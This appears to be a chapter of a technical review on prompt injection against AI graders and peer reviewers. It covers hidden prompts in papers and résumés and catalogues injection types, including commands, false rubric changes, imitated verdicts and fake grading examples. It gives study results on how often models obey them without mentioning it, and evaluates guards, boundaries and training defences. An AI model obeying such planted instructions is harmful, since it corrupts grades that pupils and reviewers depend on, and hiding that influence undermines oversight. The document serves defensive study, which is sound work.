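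Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for stock phrases on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. Ten papers contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. In the other three, the instructions specified which strengths to praise and limited criticism to minor points. Lin expected the true number to be higher, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they send to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

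One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended hiding prompts as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. Lin rejects that defence because a neutral instruction would catch them just as well, and all of these prompts favoured the authors. The organisers of ICML 2025 drew the same distinction in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They called it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt to get a favourable review, even though their reviewers weren't allowed to use language models, but they accepted hidden prompts that only detect such use.

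A year later, ICML's organisers set traps of this kind themselves. They chose two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. After checking every case by hand, they rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers. The result confirms that hidden text in PDFs reaches the models people use in practice. It is weaker evidence that hidden text can change grades, because a model may be more likely to add a harmless phrase than to change its verdict.

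Lin's search in July 2025 found no hidden prompts in peer-reviewed papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that such prompts had appeared in peer-reviewed papers by 19 November 2026. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from one of its biomedical engineering journals after the paper's five authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions for an AI reviewer.

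### Cleaning a text before grading

An operator can prevent most of these problems by grading only what a person would see. The order of the steps matters:

1. Keep the original file and render it as a reader would see it.
2. Extract only the visible text. For a web page, this means dropping comments, metadata and hidden elements. For a PDF, it means comparing the extracted text with the page image.
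3. Normalise the characters by deleting invisible ones and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets.
4. Log everything that the first three steps removed or changed, with its position and the reason.
5. Grade the original text and the cleaned text in separate requests, and use the cleaned score as the grade.
6. Send the answer to a person if the two scores differ by a large amount.

For the second step, Zhang and colleagues used simple rules to flag type smaller than 4 points, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and areas where the text left almost no visible mark. A language model then judged whether the flagged passages looked deliberate. In a second method, they gave the rendered pages and the extracted text to a model that accepts images and asked it for the differences. This cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with a hundredth of a cent for the rules.

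Neither method is reliable enough to reject anyone automatically. When both flagged a résumé, manual checks confirmed all 100 cases in a sample. When only the rules flagged one, 60 of 100 cases were genuine. When only the image comparison did, 41 of 85 were genuine, often because the model had labelled visible text as hidden. Text that really is hidden may still not come from the writer. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS also hid prompts in papers in 2026 to catch AI peer reviews, and one reviewer at first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the organisers' prompt, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

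Comparing a file's text with what is visible on the page is a better way to find hidden text than checking the wording alone. Zhang and colleagues ran general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found only five of these and PromptArmor only seven, because most of the hidden text was ordinary professional vocabulary. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged nearly all the clean résumés.

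The grader can't be relied on to report hidden text either. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested plain-text instructions, and the leading models mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of trials.

In the running example, the keyword form gives 14/14 for the source and 4/14 for the cleaned text, a difference of 0.71. Smaller differences can arise by chance, so the operator should first grade some cleaned texts twice and set the threshold above the usual difference between the two scores. A small difference doesn't prove that nothing was hidden, because the hidden text may not have influenced this grader. The log is meant to catch such cases. If cleaning changed nothing, the second grading is unnecessary.

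Cleaning leaves visible keywords and instructions in place. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a cleaning and detection program on 104 short synthetic résumés. It flagged all 64 with hidden or disguised instructions and none of the 32 clean ones, but missed four of the eight with instructions in plain view. Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector, and the program doesn't yet handle PDFs, so real documents would probably be harder to check.

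### When cleaning removes part of the answer

In a programming exercise, comments may be part of the work. If a criterion requires the pupil to explain why a loop ends, the explanation will often be in a comment, and a cleaner that strips comments will make the grader mark it as missing. But *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that comments declaring the code correct, or appealing to an authority, could lead a language model to accept incorrect code. The operator can judge correctness on the code without its comments, ideally by running it, and judge the explanation separately with the comments included.

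A pupil could also hide keywords in image descriptions, which most readers don't see. But blind readers depend on these descriptions, and in an exercise on building accessible web pages, the teacher marks them too. In other work, they may be the only way for a text-only grader to learn what a diagram shows. The operator could send them to the grader under a separate label, but someone should still compare them with the pictures when they affect the score.

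Deleting all invisible text can damage scanned documents even more. Many scanned PDFs consist of a picture of the page with an invisible layer of recognised text over it to make the file searchable, so the deletion would remove the whole answer. For these files, the operator should run text recognition on the page image and use the result.

Character normalisation can also damage equations and writing in other languages. Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, so removing them can change the text. Replacing look-alike letters could corrupt a Russian word or a Greek symbol in an equation. The operator should replace letters only in words that mix alphabets, and exempt mathematics.

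Rules that flag text by its colour or size can wrongly flag ordinary formatting. Zhang and colleagues reported false alarms on decorative text, fragments of watermarks, and unusual headers and footers. Barach points out that such errors are unlikely to affect all applicants equally, because their formatting depends on the templates and software they can get.

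## How often instructions inside the text move the grade

Cleaning a file removes hidden text, but not an instruction to the grader that a pupil types in plain view. In some published tests, such instructions hardly change the grade, while in others they raise it for every answer. Much of the difference comes from which model does the grading, but the wording of the instruction and what each study counts as a success also matter.

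### One stream of text

The model receives the operator's instructions and the pupil's answer as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and bases its reply on the whole sequence. In chat models, special markers separate the operator's standing instructions from later messages, and training makes the model more likely to follow the standing instructions when the two conflict. But it does not always follow them, and many grading prompts put the rubric and the answer in the same message anyway. Prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

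Labels that mark where the answer starts and ends don't remove the problem, because they are also text and a pupil can type them. The injections in published tests are mostly of these kinds:

- A direct command tells the grader to award full marks.
- A false correction claims that the rubric, the reference answer or the question has changed, or gives the grader a more lenient role.
- An imitation of the prompt's format makes the answer seem to end early, so that the rest looks like the operator's words or a finished verdict.
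- False grading examples show poor answers with full marks, in the style of the worked examples that operators use.
- In an automated search, a second model writes an injection, sees what scores it earns and revises it.

Lermen and Kvapil (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, tested several injections on two OpenAI models that were asked to rate ten short texts about fruit for humour, from 1 to 5. A direct command raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average from 2.9 to 4.1. GPT-4 ignored the command, and one of its replies included a remark that the instruction was not part of the joke. But when the injection imitated a finished grading, GPT-4 gave all ten texts a 5.

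In a second test, the prompt clearly marked off each of 15 arithmetic answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had solved eight of the tasks, but 14 answers passed once they imitated those marks and replaced the real task with an easier one. In a third test, GPT-4 rated 24 plans for deceptiveness, giving an average of 2.92. Of three injections meant to lower that average, two lowered it, to 2.63 and 1.33, and one raised it to 3.29. Lermen and Kvapil presented these results as a proof of concept on very small datasets. They worried less about people adding such text than about future models that might add it to their own answers without being told to.

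### Long papers and leading models

In April 2026, Wanjura and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a much larger test of newer models. They used 72 student papers and 72 considerably longer research papers. The graders scored each paper from 0 to 2 on five criteria: clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. The grading instructions steered scores towards the middle of the range, which left room for them to rise.

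The grader scored each paper without an injection and in six altered versions. The injection was either one sentence or a long, insistent paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Grading every version ten times produced about 10,000 gradings per set-up, and roughly 40,000 in total across the four set-ups with leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings.

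Across these models, injections raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in practice. On the longer papers, however, injections at the beginning or in the middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, while those at the end had no effect.

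Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, rose by nearly 20 points on average. Long injections at the end affected its scores most, the opposite of Gemini's pattern, so no single position in a paper is safe for every grader. Long injections had more than twice the effect of short ones on the leading models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

The leading models mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of trials. The rate was 4.1% when the instruction was in the middle of the paper and 0.1% when it was at either end. They mentioned the instruction less often when it was a long paragraph than when it was a single sentence (0.6% against 2.3%), although the paragraph had a larger effect on grades. GPT-4o mini never mentioned the instruction in either form.

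### Short answers and smaller models

Two months later, a Michigan State University study reached a much more alarming conclusion. For *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the grading model nor the rubric and adds the same text to every answer, as a student could in an exam.

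The study measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked answers that score higher than the same answers without the attack. Across five graders and three kinds of attack, the average was 56.9%. The first kind consisted of five short hand-written injections that gave a command or a false correction. Averaging the published figures over the four subject collections gives these results for that kind, in per cent, with the change in score as a share of the full scale:

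| Grader | Attack success rate | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | +61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | +43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77 | +23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | −1 |

The 100% rate for Llama means that none of the counted answers started with full marks, since a full mark could not have gone up.

The second kind came from an automated search. An attacking model wrote an injection, tried it on practice questions with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and could revise it for up to a fixed number of rounds. These injections generally worked less well than the hand-written ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to limited feedback, because the attacker couldn't tell from a score why an attempt had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10% on the first two kinds in every collection.

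The third kind of attack placed 32 false grading examples before the answer. Claude's scores then rose for between 20% and 72% of answers, depending on the collection. Its resistance to plain commands evidently didn't extend to examples that only show very lenient grading. Anyone who opened a short answer would easily notice 32 extra questions and grades in front of it, and a length limit might not leave room for them.

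Li and colleagues also measured how the hand-written injections change a model's attention, the weights it gives to earlier parts of the text as it produces each new word. In Qwen3-4B, an injection received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell about five times as much as attention to other parts of the prompt. This fits the idea that an injection competes with the rubric, but the result comes from one small model, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines a verdict.

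### When a higher score is only noise

Wanjura and colleagues report an average rise, while Li and colleagues' main figure counts any rise as a success, however small. An answer on the seasons that goes from 4/14 to 6/14 is a success by the second measure, although it would still fail with a pass mark of 0.6. An average doesn't show how the gains are spread across papers. A rise of 2.6 percentage points could mean that every paper gains 2.6 percentage points, or that one paper in ten gains 26 and the rest gain nothing.

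Counting any rise in score as a success also counts chance variation between gradings. Suppose a grader gives the same unaltered answer 2 points four times out of five and 1 point otherwise. The second of two gradings will be higher than the first 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), so an injection with no effect would appear to succeed 16% of the time. Averaging doesn't help as long as any rise counts. If each score is the average of five gradings, the second average is higher 34% of the time, because averages tie less often than single scores and even a small increase counts.

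Li and colleagues graded every answer five times and published averages, but gave no success rate for answers regraded without an injection, which would show how often noise alone counts as success. With the automated attack, GPT-5 mini's success rate on the artificial-intelligence questions was 28.8%, one of the lower figures they reported, but the average score rose by only 3% of the scale, which was not statistically significant. Losses on some answers must have nearly offset gains on others, so either the injection pushed scores in both directions or much of the 28.8% was noise.

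How much a grader's marks vary on the same work depends on the task. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of homework grading in a university machine-learning course, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each graded unchanged work five times and gave only 3 of 23 students the same total every time. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, did so for 15 students. But each total covered 26 questions, so one changed mark was enough to alter it. If the marks varied independently, about 7% or 8% of GPT-5's marks on single questions changed at least once. That much noise could not explain a success rate of 28.8%, though short answers marked under a different prompt may vary more.

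This objection doesn't apply to the high rates in the table. Noise that is as likely to lower a score as to raise it can't produce a success rate above 50%, and it doesn't move the average. So the injections clearly worked on Llama, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen. A rate of 20% or 30% without a clear rise in the average is only weak evidence that an injection worked.

Other researchers have begun to include controls in their measurements. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the original task, counts an attack as successful only if the same change does not appear when the same sample is run without the attack. A single control run can still miss a change that happens only occasionally. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests injections in long texts, reports how often a model meets the attacker's goal without any injection. In one set of results for paper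 reviews, that rate was 3%, compared with 100% under each of six simple attacks, so noise had little effect on those results.

### Reconciling the results

The two main studies conflict much less when their results are put on the same scale. The average rise was close to zero for a large Claude model in both studies, but nearly 20% of the scale for GPT-4o mini and 23% for GPT-5 mini. The averages of 2.6 points and 56.9% look incompatible mainly because the first covers the strongest models from three companies, while the second covers Claude Sonnet and four smaller or cheaper models and includes false examples.

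In the Estonian study *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model between these groups, on 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade exam essays. They added a sentence to the end of each essay demanding the maximum score. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays on nine criteria, with a separate call for each criterion and no warning about injections. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, or 24% of the scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

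The study did not regrade the essays without the injection, but chance is very unlikely to have raised all 100 scores. GPT-4.1 gave the full set of ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average. If the sample was typical, the injected sentence closed about 70% of the gap between that average and full marks. Grading each criterion separately gave no protection, because every call included the whole essay, with the instruction in it.

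*Beyond Unit Tests* also tested GPT-4.1, in a grading system with several built-in defences. None of six injections raised the scores GPT-4.1 gave to deliberately weak answers to three questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the score on one question, by an average of one point out of ten, but none did on the other two. Some injections lowered the score, apparently by drawing attention to the answer's flaws. The comparison with the Estonian essays suggests that defences help, but it can't isolate their effect, because the tasks and injections also differed and this test had only 18 attacked notebooks.

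In tests on research papers, the effect of an inserted instruction depended on its wording and position. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added a widely known command to 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by about 0.35, to 7.21. Moving the command changed the rating more than repeating it did. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), wording mattered most. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, the most effective wording almost completely determined the outcome, while weaker versions had far less effect. The effect also differed between papers from different conferences, and models in the GPT-5 family were much more resistant than several others.

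Some open-weight models also resist injected instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found clear shifts in most of the reviewing models it tested, but little or none in Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. But in Li and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised its score for every answer that contained a hand-written injection. Model size may partly explain the difference, although the attacks and texts also differed.

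A fixed, hand-written injection also gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searches for effective text was the most successful against four of five grading models, with a success rate of up to 73.8%. Li and colleagues found that searched injections were weaker, so automated search isn't always more dangerous. Injections developed against one open model also worked on another in 50% to 63% of cases, so an attacker may be able to practise on a free model without access to the real grader.

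The effect of text length is harder to assess. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the longer papers, even though a single sentence makes up a smaller share of a long paper than of a short answer. Prompt layout could also matter. Li and colleagues placed the student's answer before the reference answer and the rubric, so a claim that the rubric had changed came before the real rubric. Neither study varied that order while keeping everything else the same.

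### Models released since mid-2026

The most recent grading test includes models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, showed each judge a better and a worse response and asked it to choose. He then added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse one. The attack counted as successful if a judge that had chosen correctly without the note chose wrongly with it. The instructions told every judge to ignore claims about grading. These are the success rates for some of the judges, in per cent:

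| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3 |

Haiku is the cheapest of the Claude models here, so a low-priced grader no longer has to be vulnerable. Its accuracy rose from 74.6% without the note to 88.1% with it, apparently because it counted the note against the response. A rubric grader may not benefit in the same way, because it has no second response to prefer and a rubric like the one on the seasons has no criterion that penalises an attempt to influence the grade.

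Jev, the low-cost classifier that did well on student chemistry answers, was far more vulnerable than the leading language models. The study tested 14 such classifiers, including Jev. The note reversed fewer than 5% of correct verdicts in five of them and between 17% and 49% in the other nine, so the classifier design is not itself the weakness. Subramanian also tried a checklist format, in which the classifier answers yes-no questions about one response at a time, much as a rubric grader does. The checklist lowered the note's success rate for eight of the nine vulnerable classifiers, including a small model called Kev-4B, where it fell from 32% to 24%. But for DReX-Max, the most resistant classifier, the checklist raised the success rate of a different injection, which imitated a system message, from 5.1% to 21.7%.

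These low rates come from tests in which the judges had been warned and Subramanian used a few fixed injections he had written himself. An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. Schneier on Security reports that, on a general prompt-injection benchmark unrelated to grading, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Over fifteen attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three language-model graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's cost comparison.

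If the fifteen attempts against Sol had been independent, about 38% of the attacks would have succeeded. The actual figure was 20.0%, which suggests that attempts nearly always fail on some tasks and repeatedly succeed on others. A pupil usually gets one attempt at an exam, but a developer who can submit to a benchmark repeatedly and see the score each time can keep the version that works.

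## Defending the grader against injected instructions

Suppose another pupil answers the question on the seasons with one weak sentence, worth 4/14, and adds a visible request for full marks. The operator can try to stop that request from deciding the grade at several points. Before grading, the operator can have a program inspect the answer and use the prompt to instruct the grader how to treat it. The grader's training may also help it resist the request. After grading, the operator can check the verdicts, compare them with another grader's, or have a person look at the answer.

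### Screening the answer first

A guard model is a separate model that checks whether a text contains an injected instruction. Many guards are small classifiers. PIGuard, for example, has 184 million parameters, while even a small grading model has several billion, so screening adds little computation. If the guard flags an answer, the operator can hold it back, send it to a person or delete the suspect passage, although deletion will sometimes remove part of an honest answer.

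Li and colleagues ran several guards against the three kinds of attack they had used on graders. The two best were PIGuard and OSS-Guard, a larger model that works from a written description of what to look for. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that really contained an attack, recall is the share of attacks that the guard flagged, and F1 combines the two:

| Attack | Guard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
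|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written injections | PIGuard | 99.6% | 93.9% | 0.96 |
| Hand-written injections | OSS-Guard | 98.3% | 95.8% | 0.97 |
| Injections from an automated search | PIGuard | 99.5% | 88.0% | 0.93 |
| Injections from an automated search | OSS-Guard | 73.9% | 6.5% | 0.11 |
| False grading examples | PIGuard | 98.5% | 78.1% | 0.86 |
| False grading examples | OSS-Guard | 37.2% | 3.3% | 0.06 |

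OSS-Guard performed best on the hand-written injections but missed more than 90% of the other attacks, so an operator who compared guards only on hand-written injections would have chosen poorly. The hand-written injections follow familiar patterns. The false grading examples contain no commands, so a guard that looks for commands has little to detect.

PIGuard's good results may not carry over to other texts either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on emails, tables and code with inserted instructions, and on the records that AI agents receive from their software tools. With each detector's threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in one of the two collections of tool records. Its training data had included complete examples in the format of the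 email, table and code benchmark. The detector that did best on the tool records had also trained on inputs in their format, though it had seen none of the test attacks. Liu did not test exam answers. An operator should therefore test a guard on real answers of the kind it will screen, with and without inserted instructions.

Detectors can also miss injections because a text is long. PIGuard caught nearly all the hand-written injections in three of Li and colleagues' four collections, but only about three-quarters of those in school essays. One possible reason is that small detectors process a limited amount of text, between 512 and 2,048 tokens in Liu's study, so an instruction at the end of a long essay may fall outside that limit. Screening a long text in overlapping pieces avoids this problem.

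### How often a flag is right

Precision depends on how many of the screened texts contain an attack, so a precision of 99.6% in a test does not by itself mean that a flagged pupil is almost certainly guilty. The figures for hand-written injections are consistent with a test set in which half the answers contained an attack. Llama Guard, another guard in the same test, caught almost none of these attacks and was still right about half the time.

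The false-alarm rate follows from the published figures. Let $r$ be the recall, $P$ the precision and $f$ the share of honest answers that the guard flags. In a balanced set, $P = r/(r+f)$, so

$$f = \frac{r\,(1-P)}{P} = \frac{0.939 \times 0.004}{0.996} \approx 0.0038$$

or about 0.4%. Now suppose that one answer in 100 contains an attack. The share of flagged answers that are attacks is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.939}{0.01 \times 0.939 + 0.99 \times 0.0038} \approx 0.71$$

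Among 10,000 answers, the guard would flag 94 of the 100 attacks and 38 of the 9,900 honest answers. If only one answer in 1,000 contained an attack, about 20% of the flagged answers would be attacks.

Even these numbers depend on a very low false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 9.4% of Liu's ordinary texts, all of them harmless. Most of these false alarms came from software documentation full of web markup, where the rate was 24.6%, and stripping the markup lowered it to 5.6%. The emails and web pages in the sample must have had a rate of roughly 1.8%. The next table keeps the recall at 94% and assumes one attack per 100 answers:

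| False-alarm rate | Honest answers flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, from Li and colleagues' figures | 38 | 71% |
| 1.8%, Liu's emails and web pages | 178 | 35% |
| 9.4%, all of Liu's ordinary texts | 931 | 9% |

Even in the best of these cases, a school that treated a flag as proof of cheating would accuse 38 honest pupils. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38% per answer, a pupil who submits 30 honest answers in a year has about an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the false alarms are independent.

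False alarms probably aren't independent, because some kinds of honest writing look more like an attack than others. A layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) raised false alarms on 5.7% of harmless texts, mostly those with language that resembled instructions, such as documentation of system commands. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a common detector, LLM Guard, on real attacks mixed with harmless texts that used similar language. The detector caught none of the attacks when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. A pupil who writes about computer security, or quotes a command in a story, therefore runs a higher-than-average risk of a false alarm.

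A flag is therefore a reason to read the answer, and any accusation has to be based on what the answer contains. A person can check this by looking for a passage addressed to the grader.

### A boundary before the answer

The operator can also defend the prompt itself with a boundary, a statement placed before the answer that everything between two markers is a pupil's work and none of it is an instruction. The program should generate a new random string for the markers with each request, because a pupil could type a fixed one. Karjus and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind for the Estonian exam essays, which they had graded with an unprotected prompt.

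Li and colleagues wrote four defensive instructions. The first was a boundary in front of the answer. A second came directly after the answer, listed common tricks and told the grader to disregard them. A third came at the end of the prompt and restated that only the official rubric and score range counted. The fourth combined all three. The table compares the success rates of these warnings with those of PIGuard, in per cent, next to the undefended rates for hand-written injections:

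| Grader | Hand-written: no defence | Hand-written: warning | Hand-written: PIGuard | False examples: warning | False examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77 | 54 | 6 | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 56 | 22 | 56 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 95 | 7 | 73 | 18 |

The warnings added only a few sentences to the prompt and changed the scores of normal answers by less than 1%, but many attacks still succeeded. Averaged over the three kinds of attack, the success rate with warnings ranged from 44% to 63% for every grader except Claude, which had a lower rate. False grading examples succeeded against Qwen3-4B about 85% of the time, with or without the warnings.

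The comparison somewhat favours PIGuard, because Li and colleagues gave each flagged answer the score it had received without the attack. In practice, an operator who flags an answer still has to work out what score it deserves. Using the earlier score also removes any increase that was only noise between two gradings.

A boundary before the answer may work better than a warning after it, because a typical language model processes each word using only the words before it. The boundary can influence how the model represents an injected instruction, while a later warning can only change what the model does with an instruction it has already processed.

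Li and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-4B by measuring how much attention the injected instruction received. The boundary reduced that attention by 54.5%, compared with 28% for the list of tricks and 32% for the final reminder. The boundary itself drew about as much attention as the list and less than the reminder, so it didn't work simply by drawing more attention to itself and leaving less for the injection.

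That is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one small model and one family of injections, and the three instructions differ in wording as well as position. A fall in attention also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in scores. A proper test would put the same sentence before the answer in one prompt and after it in another, then compare the grades.

Tests outside grading don't clearly favour either position. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested one prompt that marks off parts of the input with special delimiters and another that repeats the operator's request after the untrusted text. Against each prompt, a fixed set of injections succeeded only about 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers broke the delimiter prompt 265 times and the repeated request 178 times, though these counts aren't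 success rates.

Boundaries have another weakness. Measurements inside models by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest that a model infers who wrote a passage more from its style than from its label. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time on leading models that were otherwise almost never fooled. In grading, a passage inside the boundary markers could have the same effect if it reads like the operator's instructions or a finished verdict.

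The choice of prompt template alone can also change a grader's robustness, by up to 40 percentage points in one benchmark that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reviews. Operators should therefore compare several templates on the model they use.

### A grader trained to keep instructions and answers apart

Developers can train a model to respect the boundary between instructions and untrusted text, instead of only asking it to in the prompt. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which a program puts the operator's instructions and the untrusted text into separate fields, divides them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the untrusted text. The developers then train the model on examples with instructions in both fields, so that it learns to follow only those in the operator's field.

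*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer a reply that follows the operator's instruction over one that follows an injected instruction. In one training example, the operator asks for a recipe, and the untrusted field contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training raises the probability of the recipe and lowers that of the answer about yoga. For a grader, the two replies would be the verdict supported by the rubric and the verdict requested in the injected text.

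This training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign always placed the injected question at the end of the untrusted text, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even a legitimate one. With Llama 3.3 70B, the task completion rate on one agent benchmark fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the injection and uses the original model's own replies as training targets. Its largest loss on any of eight capability tests was 2.7 percentage points.

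Training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with an unrelated request inserted. When asked to paraphrase sentences that were themselves commands, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model, which often carried out the command instead. A grader needs the same ability when a pupil quotes an order or writes instructions as part of the answer.

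The same tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two commercial models from 2025 with their own defences. Both resisted nearly all injections in agent tasks, but in the SEP tasks the injected request succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Grading is closer to a text task than to operating software, so a vendor's figures for agents may overstate how well a grader would resist injection. However, SEP's injected requests are harmless, and answering one alongside the main question does less damage than changing a mark.

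Meta-SecAlign held up much less well against attackers who adapt. An automated attack with access to the model's weights succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attribute part of the problem to the training objective. Let $x$ be an input with an injection and $x_0$ the same input without it, $y^+$ the reply that ignores the injection and $y^-$ the reply that follows it. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. Meta-SecAlign minimises

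$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the original one. But the original model tends to follow injections, so staying close to it on $x$ preserves some of the fault. SecPO replaces $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$ with $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_0)$ in both fractions. The model then stays close to what the original would have done if the injection had not been there.

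SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, which another model searches for during training. With up to 800 attempts per agent task, the strongest attack succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Performance on nine capability tests did not drop noticeably. *SecOPD* (2026) gives feedback on every token instead of whole replies, so training can suppress only the words that an injection added. It reports that the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about a tenth as often as it did against the best earlier method. Neither method was tested on grading.

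An operator who uses a commercial model can't retrain it this way, but can use its instruction hierarchy, a ranking that developers train into a model so that it follows the more trusted source when instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and finally tool output. A grading program that puts the rubric and the answer into one message gives both the same rank. It would be better to put the rubric in the system or developer message and supply the answer as tool output, if the vendor's interface allows it.

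In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) strengthened this ranking in GPT-5 Mini by training it on simple tasks whose results ordinary code could check, while another model wrote conflicting lower-ranked messages. The firm then paid 127 people to attack the original and retrained models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the retrained version, averaging 52. Retraining also lowered the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%.

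The instruction hierarchies that companies have deployed still have some gaps. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work that found a lower-ranked message could override a higher-ranked one by claiming authority or expertise. A pupil could attempt this by writing text that poses as a note from the exam board.

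A defence also looks better when the attacker can't adapt to it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on a small Qwen model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across several defences, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong at first, including PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign. Larger models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust leading model resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker was allowed the most attempts. A pupil who can submit only once is in a far weaker position than these attackers.

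### Checking the grader's explanation

Li and colleagues noticed that when a grader followed an injected instruction, its explanation often cited the "updated" instructions as the reason for the higher score. They therefore added an output guard, a model that reads the explanation and withholds the grade if it finds such a remark.

The output guard catches a manipulated grader only if the grader's output shows signs of the injection. In the Wharton School's test, the leading models' responses hardly ever referred to the injected instruction. Li and colleagues also knew their attacks when they designed the guard, and new attacks may leave different traces or none.

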